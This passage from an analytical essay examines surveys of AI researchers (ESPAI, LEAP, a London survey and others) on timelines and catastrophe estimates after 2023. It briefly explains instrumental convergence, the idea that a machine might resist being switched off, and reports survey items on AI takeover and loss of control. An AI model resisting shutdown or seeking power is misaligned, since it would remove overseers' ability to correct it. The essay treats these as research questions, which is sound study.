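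These figures show that concern in the field was widespread in October 2023, and that much of it was about people misusing AI or sharing its benefits unfairly. They don't show whether concern had grown, because there are no earlier answers to compare them with. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may have reported high concern about a scenario because they thought it likely, because they thought it disastrous, or both.

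The question about the pace of AI progress also has no earlier wave for comparison. AI Impacts asked 675 people what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 4.8% chose "much slower", seven months after Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause. The letter had not persuaded most of the field that slowing down was best, but we can't tell from one survey whether it had persuaded anyone. Later surveys on slowing AI used different questions.

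More than half of respondents (55%) thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of the general public rather than Hinton and Bengio, but the result is still surprising for a field that had supposedly just become worried about AI risk.

### Why shorter timelines did not raise the risk estimates

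Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years earlier, but their median estimates of the chance of catastrophe did not change. If human-level machines might be dangerous, it seems natural to worry more when they are expected sooner.

The wording of the risk questions is probably part of the explanation. Respondents answer the extremely bad outcome question on the assumption that HLMI will arrive, and the two extinction questions that AI Impacts repeated have no deadline, so a disaster in 2090 counts as much as one in 2040.

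A deadline might not have made much difference. The 2022 forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. The 2023 forecast gives 50% by 2047. If a researcher held both forecasts in turn and always put the chance of HLMI having an extremely bad effect at 5%, her estimate of the chance that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and turn out extremely badly would rise from about 1.7% to 2.5%. That is an increase of about half, but a change of less than one percentage point would be very hard to detect in answers as scattered as these.

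The only risk question with a deadline, "within the next 100 years", can't show a change between surveys because AI Impacts added it in 2023. The deadline is also very distant, and the mean answer was 1.8 points lower than on the same question without a deadline (95% interval for the difference –0.3 to +3.9 points, calculated from the published standard deviations). Measuring alarm about timing would require a question with a deadline of perhaps ten or twenty years, worded the same way in both waves.

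Another possibility is that researchers think about timing and danger separately. Someone impressed by GPT-4 may conclude that HLMI is closer without concluding that it will be harder to control. Other answers fit this, since respondents' expectations of what would follow HLMI stayed much the same even as they changed its date. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology within the same two years was also steady, at 20%.

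Respondents to the 2023 wave also rated how likely the most advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Most (81%) thought it likely or very likely that at least some of these systems would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. Taking "actions to attain power", which is central to many arguments that AI could cause extinction, was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

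The longer record points the same way. Concern about safety and alignment grew a great deal between 2016 and 2022, while the date for HLMI moved by one year. The date then moved by 13 years while concern hardly grew. If the typical researcher's worry depended mainly on when HLMI would arrive, the two should have moved together in at least one of these periods. (HLMI did get closer between 2016 and 2022, but mostly because six years had passed.)

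Respondents may also have answered each question without connecting it to the others. They had about 16 minutes for a survey on many subjects. As a group, they gave dates decades apart for tasks and occupations, and rated losing control of AI as a likelier cause of extinction than AI in general. If they treated the questions separately, they would not necessarily have raised their estimate of the risk just because they had changed a date a few pages earlier.

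Finally, two changes may have cancelled each other out. A researcher could have thought that a shorter wait left less time to make AI safe, but been reassured that chatbots mostly followed instructions. This is speculation, which the published totals can neither support nor rule out.

### What the data can test

AI Impacts has published anonymised individual answers, which allow a partial test. Nearly everyone who forecast HLMI in 2023 also answered the extremely bad outcome question. If respondents who forecast early dates gave no higher risks than those who forecast late ones, that would suggest most researchers treat timing and danger as separate questions. A link would be harder to interpret, because people already worried about AI may be quicker to believe it is coming soon.

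Regional differences hint that when respondents expect HLMI affects their risk estimates only on questions that do not assume HLMI. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. On the question that assumes HLMI, their median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as for North Americans. On the extinction questions, which do not assume it, their median was 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans. However, the regions may differ in many other ways, and a small difference in opinion can double a median.

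These answers can't show whether researchers deliberately separate timing from danger or just fail to connect them. Surveyors could test this by asking the same person for the chance of disaster if HLMI arrived in 2035 and if it arrived in 2075.

Two of the repeated questions concern what people should do now, so the answers should have changed if shorter timelines had alarmed many researchers. The share who wanted society to prioritise safety research rose by only one point, while the share who called working on alignment "today" less valuable than other work fell from 40% to 30%. The second change is the best sign in ESPAI that the shorter timelines made the problem feel more pressing, though it is modest.

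### How this compares with Hinton and Bengio

As Hinton and Bengio shortened their timelines, they also grew more worried about AI. Researchers in the field shortened their timelines too, either at the same time or later, but their estimates of the danger did not rise to match.

Hinton may have been closer to the typical respondent than his public alarm suggests. He already doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine, and his clearest change in 2023 was to expect such a machine sooner. If he had answered ESPAI before and after that change, he might have moved his HLMI forecast forward by decades and barely changed his answer about its long-run effect. Bengio's change went further, because he also came to believe that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If many respondents had changed their minds as Bengio did, their risk estimates should have risen.

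The two men also ended up with much shorter timelines than the field. Both thought that general-purpose or human-level AI might take 20 years or less, and perhaps only five. ESPAI respondents' combined estimate of the time until a 50% chance of HLMI, a more demanding standard, fell from 37 years to 24. That longer timeline gave them less cause for alarm.

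## Asking the same researchers twice

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave of ESPAI, so the results cannot show whether any particular researcher changed her mind. This matters for 2023, because Hinton and Bengio could have alarmed many of their colleagues while ChatGPT reassured about as many others, leaving the overall results little changed.

### How changes of mind can cancel out

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the same ten answer again a year later.

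| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Second survey | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

B, C and D have become much more worried, while G, I and J have become much less worried. Both rows still contain the same ten numbers, so anyone who saw them without the letters would not know that six of the ten researchers had changed their minds. In both surveys the median is 5%, the mean is 10.4%, and four people answer 10% or more.

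The median can stay the same while people change their answers, as long as equal numbers cross it in each direction. But on ESPAI's extinction questions, the means and spread of the answers also barely changed between 2022 and 2023, so any changes in individual researchers' answers must have roughly cancelled out in size as well as in number.

Only a panel can show such changes, but people's answers can also change when their opinions haven't. Someone who is guessing may write 5% one day and 10% the next. For the same reason, people whose first answer was unusually high will tend to give a lower one the second time.

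### The 2019 survey and its panel

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe a 2019 survey that included both new respondents and people who had been surveyed before. As far as the team knew, nobody had previously asked the same people for forecasts of AI progress more than once.

For the fresh sample, the team wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018. They received 524 responses (20%) and used 296 of them in the forecasts. Most of the people they left out had skipped the forecasting questions. For the panel, they wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 wave of ESPAI. They received 84 replies (24%) and could match 49 of them to the HLMI forecasts the same respondents had given three years earlier.

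The fresh sample gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060. Zhang and colleagues get 2058 from the 2016 answers using the same method, which differs slightly from the one behind ESPAI's published date of 2061. However, the fresh sample was asked about an easier standard than ESPAI's. Machines had to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than all tasks, and only had to do them better than the median person paid to do them.

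Panel members saw the original ESPAI definition both times. Their combined date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, the opposite direction from Hinton's later change. To test whether chance could explain this, Zhang and colleagues compared the difference between the panel's 2016 and 2019 probability curves with the differences they got by randomly shuffling answers between the two years. A test of the overall distance between the curves gave p = 0.10, and a test of the largest vertical gap, which was 19 percentage points, gave p = 0.11. This means a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if nothing had really changed, so the shift was not statistically significant at the usual cut-off of p = 0.05.

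The team also tested the two forms of the question separately. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | People | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 22 | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 22 | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 27 | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 27 | 47 | 40 |
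| Years until a 90% chance of HLMI | 27 | 97 | 100 |

The 27 people who named years showed no sign of a consistent change (p = 0.86). Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the answers fell (p = 0.03). Those 22 may have come to expect HLMI later. "Within 40 years" ended three years later in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 one, so people who hadn't changed their expected dates should have given slightly higher probabilities, but the median more than halved. However, Zhang and colleagues ran this test twice, once for each form of the question, which made a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. The standard correction doubles the smaller unrounded p-value, to 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off.

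The panel was also small, and it under-represented people with a first degree from Asia. They made up 14% of those who replied in 2019 but 29% of those who did not. Researchers from Asia tend to expect HLMI earlier, so having too few of them may have made the panel's dates somewhat late in both years.

### Individual opinions about HLMI's effects

Sixty-eight people answered the question about HLMI's long-run effect in both years. Zhang and colleagues assigned each outcome a value of 2 ("extremely good"), 1 ("on balance good"), 0 (neutral), –1 ("on balance bad") or –2 ("extremely bad"), then weighted these values by the probabilities each person gave to get that person's score. The average score was 0.48 in 2016 and fell by only 0.006 (p = 0.94).

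Individual scores seem to have changed much more than the average. The standard error of that average change is 0.092. If it was calculated by pairing each person's two answers, as the published statistics suggest, the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.76. A researcher who moved 25 percentage points from "on balance good" to "extremely bad" would change her score by 0.75. Changes of roughly that size were therefore common, and they went in both directions, much as in the ten-person example. Some were probably noise, from people guessing how to divide up 100%. Two rounds three years apart cannot separate noise from changed opinions, but asking the question again after a week or two would have shown roughly how much noise to expect.

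Individual answers moved up and down during three years without any wave of famous warnings. So if a panel had found many researchers more worried in late 2023, that alone would not have shown that Hinton or Bengio had persuaded them. The number who had become more worried would also have had to exceed the number who had become less worried.

Such a panel would have to be much larger than this one. The 95% interval for the average change runs from about –0.19 to +0.18. If seven of the 68 researchers, about one in ten, had each moved 20 points from "on balance good" to "extremely bad", the average would have fallen by only 0.06, which is well within that margin, so a panel of this size could miss the change.

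In any case, the survey ended too early. Its last answers came in March 2020, almost three years before Hinton's "slow eureka moment".

### Why the 2019 estimate of disaster was lower

In 2019, 373 people across the fresh sample and the panel answered the question about long-run effects. Their median probability for "on balance bad" was 10%, the same as in 2016. For "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", their median was 2%, compared with 5% in each published wave of ESPAI, and their mean was 7%.

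The question and its five answer options were the same in 2016 and 2019, so their wording cannot explain much of this. The fresh sample, however, saw a new definition of HLMI. It described machines that do most paid tasks better than the median worker, which may seem less dangerous than the old definition's machines that do everything better than anyone. The scores are consistent with this, averaging 0.63 among people who saw the new definition and 0.48 among those who saw the old one. But the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the comparison is also between new respondents and people who had agreed to take part a second time.

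The sample may have mattered too. Both surveys covered authors at the same two conferences, but three years apart. In the fresh sample, PhD students made up 33% of those who answered and 20% of those who did not. That would lower the 2019 figure only if students worried less than senior researchers, but in ESPAI's 2023 wave the most experienced researchers were, if anything, less worried than the rest.

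There may have been a real dip, but the median is too coarse a measure to show that it was large. If nine in every hundred respondents to ESPAI's 2023 wave had answered below 5% instead of 5% or more, that wave's median would also have fallen below 5%.

The panel is weak evidence against a real dip, since its members saw the same definition in both years and their average score did not change. The most likely explanation seems to be the new definition combined with the coarseness of the median, although the panel was too small to rule out a modest change in opinion. If the dip was real, researchers' worry must have grown quickly afterwards, because the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 14% in ESPAI's 2022 wave, twice the 2019 figure. Much of the growth in worry between 2016 and 2022 would then have come after 2019 but before ChatGPT.

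### Panels since the conversions

A larger panel now exists, but its first questions went out in the summer of 2025, too late to show what happened in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is to spend three years following AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

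LEAP's experts are a broader group than machine learning researchers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered the second round of questions, in August and September 2025, included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Because fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, even a clear change in the experts' views might not reflect a change among machine learning researchers.

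The first question LEAP repeated was about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panelists placed AI on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with their answers in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among experts and superforecasters together, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% down by more than one, so these large moves mostly cancelled out in the average. Because the scale measures only the size of AI's impact, someone who moves from 8 to 9 may expect a much better future or a much worse one.

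LEAP first asked about catastrophe in May and June 2026, so until it repeats the question, nobody can tell from the answers whether its experts are becoming more worried. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of one caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The last figure matches ESPAI's median, but the two surveys asked about different outcomes. Unlike LEAP's question, ESPAI's extinction questions include a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, and they exclude a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity.

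The same round does help show whether experts connect the speed of AI progress with its danger. ESPAI's respondents moved their forecasts for HLMI 13 years earlier without raising their estimates of disaster. LEAP asked people to estimate the risk in two scenarios for 2030, a slow one in which AI was still only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave policy and society less time to adapt.

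So experts do treat faster progress as more dangerous when a question sets the two speeds side by side. This makes it more plausible that ESPAI's respondents did not connect their answers to separate questions. It doesn't prove this, because LEAP's experts are a different group, and the contrast between the scenarios may itself have prompted different answers. Part of the gap may also come from people who think dangerous AI may not arrive this century if progress is slow until 2030.

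### Repeated questions over weeks or hours

One small group did answer the same question twice while the conversions were happening. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Hinton's departure from Google became public during those weeks, with no obvious effect on either group. The participants don't represent the field, because the organisers chose them for their strong disagreement and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. But both groups expected to change their own estimates if their peers changed theirs, which is how a famous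 researcher's change of mind might influence others.

Other studies repeat a question to bring experts' answers closer together. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one from late 2025 in which experts rated AI risks anonymously over three rounds, reading one another's reasoning in between. Any change between rounds would show how experts respond to their colleagues' arguments over a few weeks, but little about how opinion had changed since 2023.

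At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience gave estimates before and after hearing Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* paired the before and after answers of 89 people. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Only eight of these self-selected attendees were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. Of the ten people who described their knowledge of the arguments about AI risk as "expert level", none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

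## Surveys that asked about risk in other ways

Between 2022 and 2026, several other teams asked AI researchers about risk, and their best-known results range from 3% to 78%. Most of the difference comes from the questions, so neither figure alone shows whether the field followed Hinton and Bengio. The same researcher can think a catastrophe is plausible, agree that her colleagues should take it seriously, put its chance at 5%, and still worry more about something else.

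None of these results can be compared with an earlier wave of the same survey, so they cannot show directly whether worry grew in 2023. They are more useful for showing what kind of worry ESPAI's percentages reflect, and whether that worry differs between company researchers, academics and safety specialists.

### Agreeing that catastrophe is plausible or worth concern

In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. Improve the News' *Survey*, a short news item, presents this as the share who "fear" such a catastrophe, which is a stronger claim. Researchers may also differ on how likely an event must be before they call it plausible, with some requiring a 2% chance and others more than 10%.

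The researchers answered the year before Hinton and Bengio announced their change of mind, so they can't have been responding to it. Their answers fit ESPAI's finding that worry was already common in 2022. According to Improve the News, nearly three quarters of the language researchers also thought AI could bring revolutionary change to society. About half of these researchers must therefore not have called a catastrophe plausible. Only asking the question again could show whether the share who did later rose from 36%.

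The 78% comes from a smaller survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. He also wrote to around 100 PhD students, some of his own LinkedIn contacts and members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. He doesn't say when he ran the survey.

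Field's participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and 78% (77% in his table of results) agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". With so few respondents, sampling error alone could make the figure about eight points too high or too low.

Someone can agree with this statement and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely, just as an engineer can say that bridge builders should be concerned about collapses while thinking that any given bridge is very unlikely to fall. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. The survey also found that 42% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, was too far away to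 be worth worrying about.

The 78% is also not a sign that opinion had changed, because in 2022, before the conversions, more than two thirds of ESPAI's respondents already wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The two statements differ, but both are easy to endorse without expecting a disaster.

### How much the respondents knew about the arguments

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The idea matters to the case for extinction risk because it suggests that a machine might resist being switched off even if nobody gave it that aim.

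Field writes in his summary that 21% of respondents had heard of the idea, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. More than 21% had therefore come across the term, though most respondents were unfamiliar with a central argument for the worry that Hinton and Bengio had made famous.

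People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that others overstate the risks. The correlation was –0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from rejecting it. But as with the similar pattern in ESPAI, people may have learned about the idea because they were already worried. The safety researchers in his survey probably account for part of the link, because they were both the most familiar with these ideas and the most worried.

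An experiment within the survey gives some direct evidence about persuasion. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, then rated the nine statements again. The texts were an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid account of near-future AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article on the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

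Participants became slightly more concerned, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing of the four, but Field could not show that it changed their opinions more than the others did. These results do not rule out an effect from Hinton and Bengio, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 20 for each text, and five minutes of reading is a much weaker influence than months of warnings from admired colleagues. They do show that a researcher can find a famous person's argument convincing without reporting a different opinion straight afterwards.

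### Naming the one thing that worries them most

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a much larger survey by a team at University College London. The team collected answers in June and July 2024, about a year after the famous researchers changed their minds. They took addresses from an online archive of research papers and wrote to 99,516 people who had posted work in one of four AI categories since 2020. These people included scientists who apply AI in other subjects and social scientists who study it, so the group was broader than ESPAI's conference authors.

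The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. It analysed only the 4,260 who finished and consented, about 4.3% of those invited. Respondents worked in at least 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations. The team offered no payment and sent the survey only in English.

One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Some people mentioned several worries, so an answer could go into up to three categories, and the percentages add up to more than 100%. The table gives the four most common worries and others related to extinction or scepticism about AI.

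| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4%, about 126 people, leaves out some people whose main worry was losing control of AI. "Existential risk" covers answers such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". The team put worries about AI that does not share human values under "alignment and control", and some worries about people losing power over their lives under "disempowerment". Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers may fall into more than one. Adding "advanced AI" and unspecified safety fears raises the upper limit to 12%.

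The 10.6% who named malicious use may also include some people who feared a different kind of catastrophe. The team sorted answers mainly by what would go wrong, not by how many people it would harm, so someone afraid of terrorists using AI to design a virus could be in the same category as someone afraid of ordinary criminals. However, the team illustrated this category with an answer from someone who said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence.

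Because of these details, the 3% figure understates worry about catastrophe in general. Still, a year after the famous warnings, only a small minority of researchers named extinction or loss of control as their chief worry.

### How a 5% median fits with 3% naming extinction

ESPAI's 5% is the median estimate of the chance of disaster, while the London team's 3% is a share of people, so both figures can be right. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and are all nearly certain that AI will spread a great deal of false information. Their median estimate of extinction risk would be 5%, but if they all worried most about false information, none of them would name extinction.

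The form of the question also greatly affects the answers. In 2023, 86% of the researchers AI Impacts asked about false information said it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 8.8% of the London respondents named misinformation as their chief worry. For worsening inequality, the figures were 71% and 3.8%. People can express strong concern about every item on a list, but an open question about "one thing" forces them to choose and to think of the item themselves. The 3.8% therefore doesn't mean that most researchers are unconcerned about inequality, and the same caution applies to extinction.

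The London team did draw something close to that conclusion in an article for Responsible AI UK, a research programme. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The results support a narrower claim, that few researchers put the existential threat first. The count leaves out anyone who ranked it second.

It is still surprising that so few researchers put extinction first. Extinction is so much worse than most other outcomes that even a 5% chance of it could reasonably rank above a near-certain but smaller harm. Anyone who multiplied the chance of each outcome by the number of people it would kill would probably put extinction at the top. Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries this way.

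One possible reason is that the researchers do not hold the 5% very firmly. Many people who write down a number because a survey requires one may rarely think about it afterwards. Another is that people tend to worry about harms they can already see or think they can do something about. Some may also expect others to solve the problem in time. We can't tell from the surveys which of these reasons apply, because nobody has published answers from the same researchers to both kinds of question.

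Researchers also expressed a good deal of optimism alongside their concern about risk. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and just 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. The typical respondent to these surveys seems to allow for a disaster without making it central to their thinking about AI.

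Hinton and Bengio did change their priorities. ESPAI's probability questions could miss this part of their change, because a person can give a risk more attention without changing her estimate of it. The London survey comes closer to measuring priorities, and it shows that by mid-2024 few of their colleagues had made existential risk a priority. Some may still have changed their minds since 2022. If only 1% would have named existential risk then, 3.4% would be a large increase, though still a small part of the field.

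### A lower bar for catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far more alarming numbers. They come from the study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and read one another's reasoning between rounds (the Delphi method). For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030.

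The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 16.6% to competition between developers. With some practical safety measures in place, their estimates stayed above 10% for five risks, including unemployment and inequality, and above 5% for all 24.

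This is much higher than ESPAI's 5% and covers only five years, but the experts were considering much smaller disasters. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. A researcher could expect AI to cause losses on that scale by 2030 and still put the chance of human extinction at zero.

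The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, about a seventieth of the highest figure in the Delphi study. Their definition of a catastrophe required over 800 million deaths, about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold.

Other differences widen the gap. The Delphi figures are means, while the 0.3% is a median, and the panels contained different people. According to MIT Sloan, the business school whose researchers helped run the Delphi study, the Delphi panel brought together AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. The study therefore does not measure opinion among machine learning researchers alone.

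Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what the experts believe, not as real-world frequencies, and say that small changes to the definitions could have moved some risks across the 10% line. They also note that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture, such as financial loss. The 24 percentages can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

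The study took place too late to show how opinion moved in 2023. It is useful here mainly as a warning against treating every published "chance of catastrophe", arranged by date, as a trend.

### Whether AI development should slow down

In early November 2026, Sandle reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. Searches for the original survey turn up only this news report. The result is weak evidence without the number of respondents, the way the surveyors found them and the exact wording of the question. The respondents could have been, for example, 2,000 conference authors or 60 people at a safety workshop.

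"More than half" is not directly comparable with the 35% of ESPAI respondents who preferred slower progress in 2023, so the difference does not show that support for slowing down grew by at least 15 points. The ESPAI question, about the pace that would make people most optimistic, covered all of AI, including its use in medicine and science. Someone who wants to halt frontier development might still like to see faster progress in those areas.

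The two also differ in what respondents are judging. Someone may think slower progress would be better for humanity but oppose imposing it, perhaps because she expects other countries to carry on. Someone else may support a temporary stop while companies improve their safety measures, yet want rapid progress over the five years as a whole.

Even if the question had been identical, the figure could have been higher in 2026 without anyone changing their mind, because "slower" means slower than the speed at the time of the survey. A researcher who was content with the speed of progress in October 2023 would have chosen "current speed" then. If development later sped up and she still preferred the old speed, she would choose "slower" in 2026.

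Surveys between those two dates used other wording. The London team asked whether people agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. Someone who disagrees may want a pause, or may only think that "as quickly as possible" leaves no room for testing. Field asked when people should build AGI. Answers ranged from "never" to as fast as possible, with little agreement within or between professional groups.

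These answers show that a substantial share of researchers had reservations about speed in 2023, 2024 and 2026, but not whether that share grew. If the November 2026 survey did draw on a broad sample of the field, it would suggest serious unease at that time, but the unease could have come from the systems and incidents of the intervening three years rather than from what Hinton and Bengio said in 2023.

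### Company researchers, academics and safety specialists

In ESPAI's 2023 wave, people in industry and academia had the same median answers to the extinction questions. The comparison matters because opinion might have changed in only one part of the field, and researchers at AI companies often see new systems before anyone else.

Field's survey gives a rough comparison that includes safety researchers. In the table, 1 is strong disagreement, 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement.

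| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

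Academics and people in industry differed only slightly on every statement, and not always in the same direction. Judging from the published averages and percentages, only about 14 people were from industry, so chance could easily have produced these differences. There were only seven or eight safety researchers, but their answers were so far from everyone else's that chance is an unlikely explanation.

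The much larger London survey also found only modest differences by employer. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also more often named hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their own chief worry. O'Donovan and colleagues report no such difference for existential risk.

Expectations about AGI made more difference. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AGI therefore went with more fear in a few people and more enthusiasm in many others. This may help explain why ESPAI's respondents moved their forecasts earlier without raising their estimates of the chance of disaster.

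Interviews from August and September 2025 showed a clearer divide between companies and universities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports what 25 researchers said about whether AI systems might take over AI research and build ever better successors, faster each time. The academics were more sceptical of such explosive progress than the researchers at leading AI companies.

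This doesn't necessarily conflict with the surveys. "Industry" in a survey can include anyone from a start-up engineer to a data scientist at a bank, whereas the interviewers used "frontier AI company" for only five firms: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at one of these firms, and four more had done so previously. People there see new systems first, but they may also have joined because they already expected AI to advance quickly, or have come to share their colleagues' outlook.

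The divide was over how fast AI might improve, and there was more agreement about how dangerous it would be. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only nine of the 25 were academics, so at least four academics were among the 20. The most common concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress in secret, rather than extinction itself.

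These 25 people were not a cross-section of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. They found some by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and others at workshops on related topics, and they reached ten of the final 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. Someone who thinks the idea is silly would be less likely to have written such a paper or to accept an hour-long interview about it. The interviews are good evidence that some well-placed researchers are worried and of the reasons they give, but not of how common the worry is.

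Only safety specialists gave clearly higher estimates of catastrophe. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed its attendees. The 59 who let the organisers share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in ESPAI. The question was not limited to AI, so the estimates may include some risk from nuclear war or other disasters.

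The size of this gap reflects who works on AI safety more than it reflects the effect of expertise. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely have a strong reason to make preventing it their job. The organisers noted that their respondents were self-selected.

Even in this group, people who gave a high estimate of a danger did not always want to concentrate on it. When the organisers asked which problems should get more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for the risk that people might use AI to seize power. On average, the group slightly favoured giving less to the risk of AI itself taking over, although those who expected AGI by 2032 favoured giving more. Many were probably thinking about which problems others had neglected rather than which were worst. This is another reason not to treat answers about priorities as estimates of risk.

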